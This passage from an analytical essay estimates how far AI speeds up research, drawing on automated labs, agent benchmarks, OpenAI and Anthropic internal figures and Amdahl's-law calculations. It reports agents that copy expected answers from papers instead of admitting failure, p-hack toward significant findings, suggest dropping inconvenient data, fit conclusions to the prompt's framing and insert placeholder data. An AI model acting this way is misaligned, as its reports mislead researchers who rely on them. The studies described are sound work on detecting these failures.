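3. Robots measure out the chemicals, assemble the cells and load them into the charging equipment.
4. Instruments record how quickly each cell loses capacity.
5. The software adds the results to its model and goes back to step 2.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice in step 2 as a score. In words:

*score = expected value of the result + a × expected information − b × cost − c × risk*

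The laboratory sets the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. A high *a* makes the software try more unfamiliar mixes, and a mix that might catch fire loses points for risk.

Each round of experiments takes as long as its slowest step. If a full test puts a battery cell through 1,000 two-hour charging cycles, it takes about 12 weeks. The software can then replan only about four times a year, whether the robots build 10 cells per round or 1,000. A quick test that ages cells in a week would allow about 50 rounds a year, but it helps only if it predicts well enough how cells age in ordinary use.

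People still do a lot of the work around this cycle. According to *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), existing automated laboratories can run only the procedures they were designed for, and adapting one to a new experiment takes extensive manual engineering. The paper proposes a system that would do this engineering itself, from the layout of the room to the robots' skills, once a person gives it a scientific goal.

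People are also needed to deal with faults. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes robust recovery from faults as still immature and warns that one false observation can distort later decisions. If a loose contact makes a good additive look bad, the software may avoid similar mixes from then on, and the team will never learn that the additive works.

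### What throughput figures leave out

*Infrastructure First* (2026) collects throughput figures for several automated laboratories, most of them older. One system makes up to 6,048 thin films a day, the biology robot Adam starts up to 1,000 experiments a day, and a materials laboratory produced just over two new materials a day. These figures depend mostly on what counts as one experiment. According to *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), a fair throughput report also includes the batch time, the number of devices running in parallel, and the resources used by failed attempts and retries.

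A more recent case comes from a group that has built seven automated laboratories. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes how the group used robots to make metal alloy powders and then tested 30 of them in two hours as catalysts for converting carbon dioxide. The two hours cover only the testing. Scientists also inspected the model that predicted which catalysts would work and used their knowledge of the chemistry to edit it by hand. *The convergent laboratory* presents this human contribution, rather than the automation alone, as the key innovation.

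Carnegie Mellon University has built a shared automated facility with more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet of laboratory space. Sharing could greatly increase progress per dollar, because an expensive robot costs less per experiment when many teams keep it busy. Throughput figures leave out the costs of equipment, engineering and repairs, so an estimate of the speed-up should include them in the cost of each usable result.

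In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, or about two a day. The chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray data was unreliable, and that many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The robots did produce samples quickly, but if the critics are right, the software misidentified them and none was a new material.

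### Checking published results with and without AI

Data analysis is easier to test than laboratory work because an evaluator can give many teams the same data. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), 288 researchers in 103 teams checked published social science. The organisers randomly assigned each team to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT in the lead. In the AI-led teams, people passed everything through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, the code or the data themselves.

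Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results with the original data and code, look for errors, and propose two further tests of whether the findings held up. The organisers counted an error as major if it could affect the article's conclusions.

| Average per team | People only | People with AI | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
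| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-led teams did worst on almost every measure, although the differences in minor errors could be due to chance. They missed more real errors than the other teams but didn't report more false ones. Participants said ChatGPT made things up, lost track of long material and got stuck in rounds of debugging. Some of the tests it proposed only repeated what the original researchers had done.

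More worryingly for an estimate of research speed, teams with an AI assistant were no faster than human-only teams and found fewer than half as many major errors. But in later discussions they said that AI had sped up their work, much as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Brodeur and colleagues can't say for certain why the assisted teams missed more errors. People may read the code less carefully when they can ask a chatbot about it.

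These teams used ChatGPT models from 2024, which are far behind today's agents. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating their work, with agents working alone on 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, fully reproduced 78% of the papers, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, reproduced 36%. Codex often failed because of missing software or file paths that worked only on the original researchers' computers, while Claude Code fixed such problems every time.

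So an agent from early 2026 did about twice as well as the AI-led teams of 2024, without human help. But the two sets of papers were different, and Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues had picked results that the original code was known to reproduce. They also didn't ask the agents to find errors, the task on which AI had fallen furthest behind.

One of their experiments included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing. Claude Code and Codex both recognised all ten as impossible. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code recognised only 63% and Codex 90%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of saying that they couldn't calculate it. A laboratory that uses an agent to check a result should therefore hide that result from the agent.

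### Agents on real scientific datasets

Writing an analysis is harder than running somebody else's code. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published biology studies, 67 gigabytes on average, and had them write the analysis. The agents received the research goal and instructions on which methods to use. Software compared the 138 tables and other outputs with the published ones, and counted an output as correct if it was close enough to preserve the main biological meaning.

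The best model in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 48% right. By mid-October, the best score on Edison Scientific's leaderboard, *BixBench3* (2026), was 52%, by Gemini 4 Argon, at an average cost of $59 per study. Agents did much worse on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data, where the 13 models in the first round averaged 10%. Failed attempts often ended too early or kept repeating the same step, and some contained made-up placeholder data.

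Spending more didn't reliably improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $34 per study, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $129 and got only 25% right. *BIABench* (2026), a test on real microscope images, also found that agents are still less reliable than experts and worse at checking their own work.

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a harder test than BixBench3, with 129 genetics problems. Agents must decide how to analyse the data, which they didn't have to do in BixBench3. The data are simulated so that the right answer is known, but they contain the kinds of faults found in real data. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31.5% of the problems at its strongest setting, whereas GPT-5 solved under 5% when work on these tests began. One expert who reviewed the problems thought agents weren't cautious enough about faults in the data.

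The same experts estimated that a typical problem would take a person 20–40 hours. At $200 an hour, 30 hours cost $6,000, while an agent costs a few dollars. A laboratory could let the agent try first, have an expert check the answer, and do the whole analysis by hand if the answer is wrong. With a success rate of 31.5%, this would save an average of about $1,890 per problem, before paying for the check. The laboratory would save money overall if the check took less than about nine hours. That seems achievable for some problems, but an expert who has to look for a subtle fault in the data may need to redo most of the analysis.

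### How cheap analysis creates false findings

Suppose the battery team tests an additive that does nothing. By chance, the cells with the additive will still do somewhat better or worse than the others. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time, so a single planned test has a 5% chance of a false finding. If the team runs *n* independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is:

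*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of several independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 23% for 5 tests, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. Different analyses of the same data are usually related, so the chance rises more slowly, but it still rises.

All of those analyses can be defensible. The team could measure a cell's life by its remaining capacity or its resistance, keep or leave out cells that failed in the first week, and compare averages or medians. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents analyse the same stock market data and found that their results differed because of the same sorts of choices that people make. When the agents analysed how trading volume had changed, almost all of the disagreement came from whether they counted shares or dollars.

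Suppose a team tests 100 additives, of which 10 work. If it plans one analysis for each additive, and that analysis detects 8 of the 10, it will also get 4 or 5 false findings from the other 90, so about a third of its findings will be false. If it instead runs 20 independent analyses for each additive and reports the most striking one, it will find nearly all of the 10, along with about 58 false ones, so 85% of its findings will be false. To learn which findings are real, it will then have to repeat 68 experiments instead of 12 or 13. The extra analyses cost almost nothing, but experiments are the most expensive part of the budget.

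Long before AI, researchers tried different analyses to get the result they wanted, but each additional analysis used to take hours or days of work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes employees who asked an agent whether their result was significant in any seven-day period, or asked it for a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. In a number of sessions, the agent suggested removing the unfavourable days.

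Agents can also do this without such a hint. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked each for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a single honest test. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate.

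The bias can also enter when an agent puts its results into words. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With neutral instructions, 10% of its runs concluded that immigration does. When the instructions told it to look for support for the hypothesis, 90% did, although its estimates barely changed. It had mostly left out the rule for deciding what would count as support.

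The simplest protection against false findings is to commit to an analysis before looking at the data. A team that wants to run 20 tests can also lower the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%. This correction works only if somebody knows how many analyses the agent considered. The agents in the simulations sometimes tried to correct for their own searching, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

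Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on resetting an agent and running it again, which a laboratory can't do with a person. The laboratory runs the agent many times on random parts of the data. If the agent picks its analysis twice as often when the result looks strong as it does overall, the laboratory doubles the reported probability that chance would produce such a result. A probability of 3% then becomes 6%, and the result is no longer significant. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. But the correction assumes that the researcher's instructions didn't depend on the data, so it can't account for someone reading the result and asking for another try.

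Cheap analysis can also expose results that depend on how the data were analysed. Gao and Xiao had agents list the defensible ways to analyse the data behind ten published management papers, reject the invalid ones and run the rest. This took hours and tens of dollars per paper, whereas an earlier project in which people tried many analyses of one dataset took about 27 person-years. The effects mostly kept their published direction but often lost statistical significance. In five papers, the data contradicted an explicit claim that the result was robust. The agents also decided which analyses were valid, so someone who knows the field needs to check their judgements.

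For comparison, when people reanalysed economics and political science papers in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. Because published research was already imperfect, estimates of AI's effect on growth should consider whether AI raises or lowers the share of findings that hold up. That depends on whether laboratories use the extra capacity for analysis to search for results or to check them. Checking also takes people's attention, and in the sprint described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026), teams produced results faster than they could evaluate them together.

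### What happened when motion data became cheap

In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for its Xbox games console. Hackers soon got it to work with ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap device that captured motion data automatically. Microsoft had designed it for games, so its release had little to do with researchers' existing plans. Furman and Teodoridis used it as a natural experiment in computer science and electrical engineering in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*. They measured researchers' output from publication records and used software that sorts papers by topic to see whether the direction of their work changed.

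After the Kinect arrived, researchers produced more and worked on more varied topics, further from their own earlier research. Both effects were stronger among people who had not worked on motion sensing before, probably because experienced motion-sensing researchers already had the equipment and skills that the Kinect made unnecessary.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that natural scientists who use AI have instead moved towards the areas that already have the most data, which could put problems with little data at a disadvantage. The Kinect sensor created data where there had been little, and automated laboratories might do the same for chemistry, but the Kinect is only one example, from one area of engineering.

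### Which fields wait for data and which for analysis

Data collection limits progress in batteries, most materials science and most laboratory biology, where researchers have to make something and then wait to see how it behaves. It limits drug development even more, because clinical trials take years. Faster analysis therefore helps these fields only a little. If AI halved the cost of the battery team's data analysis, which is 10% of its budget, the team would make about 5% more progress per dollar.

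Analysis limits research more in fields where large datasets already exist. OpenAI argues that genomics is becoming one of these fields, because sequencing is now so cheap that interpreting the results holds researchers back. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, since it sells the agents that would do the interpreting, but sequencing costs have fallen enormously. Research on financial markets and much of quantitative social science also use existing data, although getting access can be slow, as in Jones's example of the census records. If a genomics team spent half its budget on analysis (again an illustrative number) and AI halved that cost, the team would make 1.33 times as much progress per dollar.

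An estimator can find out whether data or analysis limits a field by asking what a team would do with twice as much data. The battery team would analyse it within weeks and publish more results, while a genomics team might add it to a backlog. The answer can change quickly, as it did for motion research after the Kinect and for protein structures after AlphaFold. Agents are least reliable on the very large datasets that cause the backlogs, so the gain in genomics may be well below 1.33 until agents improve.

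## Measuring several tasks at once inside AI companies

Most tests of AI in research cover one task at a time, such as fixing software or analysing a dataset. AI companies can track many tasks at once, because their researchers work on computers and pass much of the work to agents whose sessions leave records. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its first account, released in September 2026, covers January to August, and a follow-up in November added figures up to October. In the first account, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build the organisation's infrastructure or manage projects.

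### How OpenAI decides that an agent succeeded

An AI classifier judges the agents' work. In the September account, it looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome remained uncertain and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a success rate a lot. Suppose agents take on 100 tasks, of which 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 remain unclear. The published rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in open-ended work, so the published rate mainly describes tasks that are easy to check.

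In the September account, successful tasks also include those an agent completed with help. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A one-line correction and an hour of explanation both count as stepping in.

The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

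As in the GeneBench-Pro example, multiplying the success rate by the length of a task gives the most time a researcher can usefully spend explaining the task and checking the result. For a three-hour task, that limit rose from about 40 minutes in March to 1.4 hours in October. For a six-hour task, it was 2.1 hours in October, so agents can save more time on each longer task even though they fail at them more often.

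Success also varied by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those two figures are for technical questions and for environments, the simulated settings in which models are trained or tested.

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
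| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The high success rate for technical questions is consistent with a change in how OpenAI's staff get help. OpenAI says that several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The success rate doesn't measure the time this saved the people who had answered those questions.

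Some of the successes may be less complete than they look. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses those mistakes, it counts the work as a success.

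Even so, agents do much worse in these records than on benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage software tasks that take people 12 hours, while OpenAI's newer agents failed at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so forecasts based on benchmarks overestimate how long a task AI can handle. The comparison is rough because the two sets of hours come from different methods, but the gap is large enough that estimators should prefer workplace records where they exist.

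Anthropic's workplace figures are higher than OpenAI's. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic sorts sessions by how open-ended the problem is, not by how long it would take a person, and another copy of Claude judges whether the session succeeded. The two companies' rates therefore aren't a valid way to compare their agents.

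### Researchers choose what to delegate

Agents' overall success rate can rise without the agents improving if researchers delegate more of the tasks that agents already do well. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve code for running models. If monitoring makes up 10% of what researchers delegate and the code tasks make up the rest, the overall success rate is 30%. If monitoring's share rises to 40%, the overall rate rises to 47%, which is close to OpenAI's figure for October.

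OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement in its agents' success rate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Its researchers used agents much more for monitoring in August than in January. They also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' progress. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving every new model the same set of tasks, including some that researchers would normally do themselves.

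The choice of tasks matters even more when someone applies the rates to another laboratory. TechRadar reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of building tasks. If these rates applied to all the hours the battery team spends on writing up, data analysis and coding, agents would take over about 111 of its 400 weekly hours, or 28%. But OpenAI measured only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If the battery team found only half of its work in these three areas suitable for an agent, the figure would be 14%, before subtracting the time spent checking the agent's work.

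### Much more agent work, slightly faster progress

OpenAI measures agent work in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. Between May and October, the number of agent-workdays per researcher per day rose from 0.5 to 5.7. An agent that gets stuck for eight hours also adds a full workday, so this figure measures how much researchers use agents rather than how much work gets done.

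At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from about $1,500 in September. The battery team's researchers cost $600 a day each, so the October level of use would cost four times their pay. Pay makes up two thirds of the team's budget, so its total costs would rise to about 3.7 times their current level, and it would have to progress more than 3.7 times as fast to gain anything per dollar. OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below its list prices. A company racing its competitors may also accept less progress per dollar in return for more progress per year, so an estimate for the whole economy has to treat these two measures separately.

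OpenAI measures output with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher.

This 17% doesn't measure what the agents contributed. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked, so the heavy use of agents covers only about the last 5 of the 15 months since August 2025. If OpenAI progressed at 14 points a year for the first ten months, it would need about 21 points a year in the last five to average 16.4, which would be about 1.5 times as fast. The average would be the same if OpenAI had been 17% faster all along, in which case the extra agents would have added nothing yet.

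The 14-point trend is also a poor estimate of progress without AI, because other companies use agents too. The index doesn't count everything researchers produce, either. For example, documented human work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, and much of the value of that work wouldn't appear in benchmark scores.

### Computing power as a limit

OpenAI's supply of AI chips grew over the same period, which makes the agents' contribution even harder to isolate. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that this rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but also with much more computing power than in 2025. The extra chips could have let researchers run more experiments even without better agents.

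Chips limit AI research the way charging equipment limits the battery team. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

An episode in August 2026 shows how scarce chips were. OpenAI had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, so it restricted work on the model to more secure environments. The following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the loss, so the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. If they had been short of ideas or code instead, many of the chips would have stood idle.

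The episode suggests that agents that only help researchers prepare more experiments will lengthen the queue. Choosing better experiments, the skill TasteVal measures, lets agents get more out of the same chips. The episode doesn't show how much faster research would go with more chips, because the waiting experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

### What researchers would give up for their agents

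OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, it values six people with agents as much as ten without. By that measure, agents make each person about 1.7 times as valuable. The answer about chips implies that agents are worth about as much as having 1.4 times the computing power. Researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips, which again suggests that chips were the scarcer input.

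The trade was hypothetical, however, so the answers are opinions. A team might also manage without four colleagues for three months but miss them badly when it next has to choose a direction. Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. Like developers' refusals to work without AI, this preference doesn't measure speed.

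OpenAI's researchers also described where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

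Researchers may remember their own contributions better than an agent's, and it is hard to tell who had an idea that came up in a long conversation. Still, the answers match how the researchers used the agents. In the September account, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asking Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than researchers. The rise between the two models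 is more informative and suggests that people's advantage in choosing what to do next is shrinking.

### An outside review of Anthropic

OpenAI chooses what to measure about itself and what to publish, whereas Anthropic let an outside organisation, METR, look at its records. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and lists some of METR's sources, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and about 15 interviews.

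METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR attributes about 80% of this acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so the speed-up from AI would be roughly 1.7. Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives speed-ups of about 1.2 to 2.6.

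In May 2026, just after Anthropic's scores jumped, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed other possible causes. Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors or have trained one unusually large model. Models might also have learned general skills that help on many benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against the large-model explanation. It is less sure about the rest. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

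METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power would prevent further gains over the next 12 months. This is consistent with the evidence from OpenAI, because research can speed up even while scarce chips keep it slower than it would otherwise be. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the review and isn't confident in its current view.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre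 CSET, had warned that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

A company can understate as well as exaggerate how much AI speeds up its research. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). METR read both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company may want to impress investors, but it may also want to avoid alarming regulators, so always lowering a company's own estimate won't correct for its self-interest.

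### Why individuals report larger gains than companies

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR found for the company. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would without AI. In October, employees answered informal polls on Slack. To avoid relying on people's impressions, METR (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 coding-agent sessions by seven METR employees would have taken without AI. It then compared these estimates with the time people actually spent.

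| What the measurement compares | Source | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Time on tasks done with a coding agent, seven people, January 2026 | METR | 1.5 to 13 |
| Own output, median of 130 people, March 2026 | Anthropic | about 4 |
| Value of own work, median in METR's survey of technical workers, March 2026 | METR | 2 |
| Own speed, Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | Infobae | up to 12 |
| Anthropic's yearly capability gains against its own past, October 2026 | Mowshowitz | 1.9 |
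| OpenAI's yearly capability gains against Epoch AI's trend, November 2026 | iXBT | 1.2 |

Several of the higher figures are probably too high even for individuals. METR calls its transcript result a soft upper bound because it covers only tasks for which people chose to use an agent. It considers the Slack polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought. In a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) also criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below 4. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a gain of 4 across the whole job would mean that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which the article describes as very unlikely.

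Even an accurate figure for one person can't simply be applied to the whole company, because code review and chips are bottlenecks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process is limited in how much it can speed up the whole.

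## Calculating how much faster research becomes

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic used to describe its code-review problem, is also the simplest way to combine the speed-ups on separate tasks into one overall figure. An analyst divides the hours each task takes without AI by that task's speed-up, adds the results, and divides the original total hours by the new total.

Suppose AI makes the battery team's literature work 3 times as fast, its coding and data analysis 2 times as fast, and its planning and writing 1.25 times as fast, while experiments take as long as before. These factors are illustrative, and the one for literature is higher than small tests of older models support.

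| Research task | Hours before | Times as fast | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and reading literature | 40 | 3 | 13 |
| Writing code | 80 | 2 | 40 |
| Choosing hypotheses and designing experiments | 40 | 1.25 | 32 |
| Running experiments | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Analysing data | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Writing up and coordination | 60 | 1.25 | 48 |
| Total | 400 | 1.41 | 283 |

The team now does what used to be a week's work in 70.8% of the time, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.708, or 1.41. Averaging the speed-up factors for each task, weighted by hours, would give 1.61. The team would do 1.61 times as much work if it kept its old timetable, reading three times as many papers but running no more experiments. Much of the extra reading would be of little use without more experiments.

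If the factors leave out the time people spend checking AI's work, the estimator has to add it. Twenty hours of checking a week, or 5% of the old total, would raise the time needed to 75.8% of that total and lower the speed-up to 1.32. If the factors come from a trial that already included checking time, adding it again would count it twice.

Literature work already takes only 13 hours, so making it instantaneous would raise the overall speedup from 1.41 to 1.48. Making experiments 1.25 times as fast would raise it to 1.54.

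Amdahl's law usually describes a single group of tasks. If a share *p* of the work becomes *N* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)*

The speed-up stays below 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) however large *N* gets. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people who work with AI agents, where *N* is the number of agents and *p* is the routine share of a project. The rest of the project is new thinking that a person has to do, and more agents don't help with it. If literature work, coding and analysis became infinitely fast, and planning and writing had the same small gains as before, the battery team would still need 200 of the 400 hours, a speed-up of 2.0.

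### Hours, dollars and months

The factor of 1.41 measures progress per hour of researchers' time. Pay makes up two thirds of the team's budget, and the other third, for equipment, materials and space, doesn't shrink when people work faster. The work that used to take a week therefore costs 81% of what it did, and progress per dollar rises by a factor of only 1.24. The team's spending on AI would lower this factor further.

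Progress per year depends on what the team can do with the saved hours. To progress 1.41 times as fast, the team has to run 41% more experiments, which takes more materials and available chargers. If every charger is already in use day and night, the saved hours may add very little progress.

Some delays involve hardly any work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each round. An AI that halved the reviewers' work would save about three hours per round. An estimate in months therefore needs to list waiting times separately from work and give them their own speedup factors.

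Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated the speed-up for a hypothetical three-year biomedical project. It consists of 24 months of desk work (reading, planning, analysis and writing) and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological processes that can't be sped up, such as the growth of a tumour. Making everything else twice as fast cuts the project from 36 months to 19.5, a speed-up of about 1.8. In their extreme case, desk work becomes 100 times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast. The project then takes 3.6 months, a speed-up of 10. The biological processes take up 3 of those months, so even infinitely fast AI couldn't get this project above a speed-up of 12.

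The extreme factors come from reports on single tasks under favourable conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues showed them to eight senior biomedical researchers, who nearly always judged them too high for generating hypotheses, designing experiments and running experiments. I'd give more weight to the factor of 2, although AI has improved since they chose it.

### When the mix of tasks can change

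Adding up the time each task takes assumes that a unit of progress always requires the same amount of each task. But a team that can write code twice as fast will probably run more simulations for each experiment, and some of those will help. The bottleneck parameter (θ) describes how far extra output from one task can make up for a shortage in another. In the limit as θ goes to negative infinity, extra output can't make up for any of the shortage. At θ = 0, doubling a task's output always raises progress by the same percentage, however much the team already produces.

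In the model of Jones, total research output is an average of the outputs of all tasks, and θ sets the type of average. At θ = −1 it is a harmonic mean, in which low values count for more than high ones. The laboratory then divides its budget among the tasks so as to get the most progress. For a list of tasks, this leads to the following formula:

*speed-up = [s₁ × λ₁^(−b) + s₂ × λ₂^(−b) + …]^(−1/b), where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)*

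Here *s₁* is the first task's share of the hours or costs before AI, and *λ₁* is the factor by which AI speeds it up. The exponent *b* lies between 0 and 1 when θ is negative.

As θ approaches −∞, *b* approaches 1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (*s₁* ÷ *λ₁* + *s₂* ÷ *λ₂* + …), where the denominator is the sum of the task times. Amdahl's law is therefore the special case in which research needs its tasks in fixed proportions.

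At θ = −1, *b* is one half. The estimator divides each share by the square root of its factor, adds the results to get 0.829, and squares the inverse of that sum, which gives the team a speed-up of 1.46 instead of 1.41.

The difference comes from how the team uses its 400 hours. With fixed proportions, it would do 41% more of everything, which would require 169 hours of experiments a week instead of 120. At θ = −1, it does best with 145 hours of experiments and 68 hours of coding. That gives it only 21% more experiments but about 70% more code, and the additional code partly makes up for the smaller increase in experiments.

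Although Jones elsewhere describes Amdahl's law as the case θ = −1, which seems to contradict this, the two descriptions agree if the team divides its hours among tasks as it did before. A harmonic mean of its task outputs then gives exactly 1.41, and moving hours to the slow tasks adds the other 0.05. Reallocation also matters in an example from Jones's San Francisco talk, in which a laboratory becomes infinitely good at half its tasks and no better at the rest. The harmonic mean of one and infinity is two, so progress doubles. If the two halves cost the same and the laboratory also moves all its money to the unimproved half, progress quadruples.

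The table shows the team's speed-up for several values of θ. The middle column uses the factors assumed above. The last column shows the speed-up if literature work, coding and analysis were infinitely fast and the other factors stayed the same.

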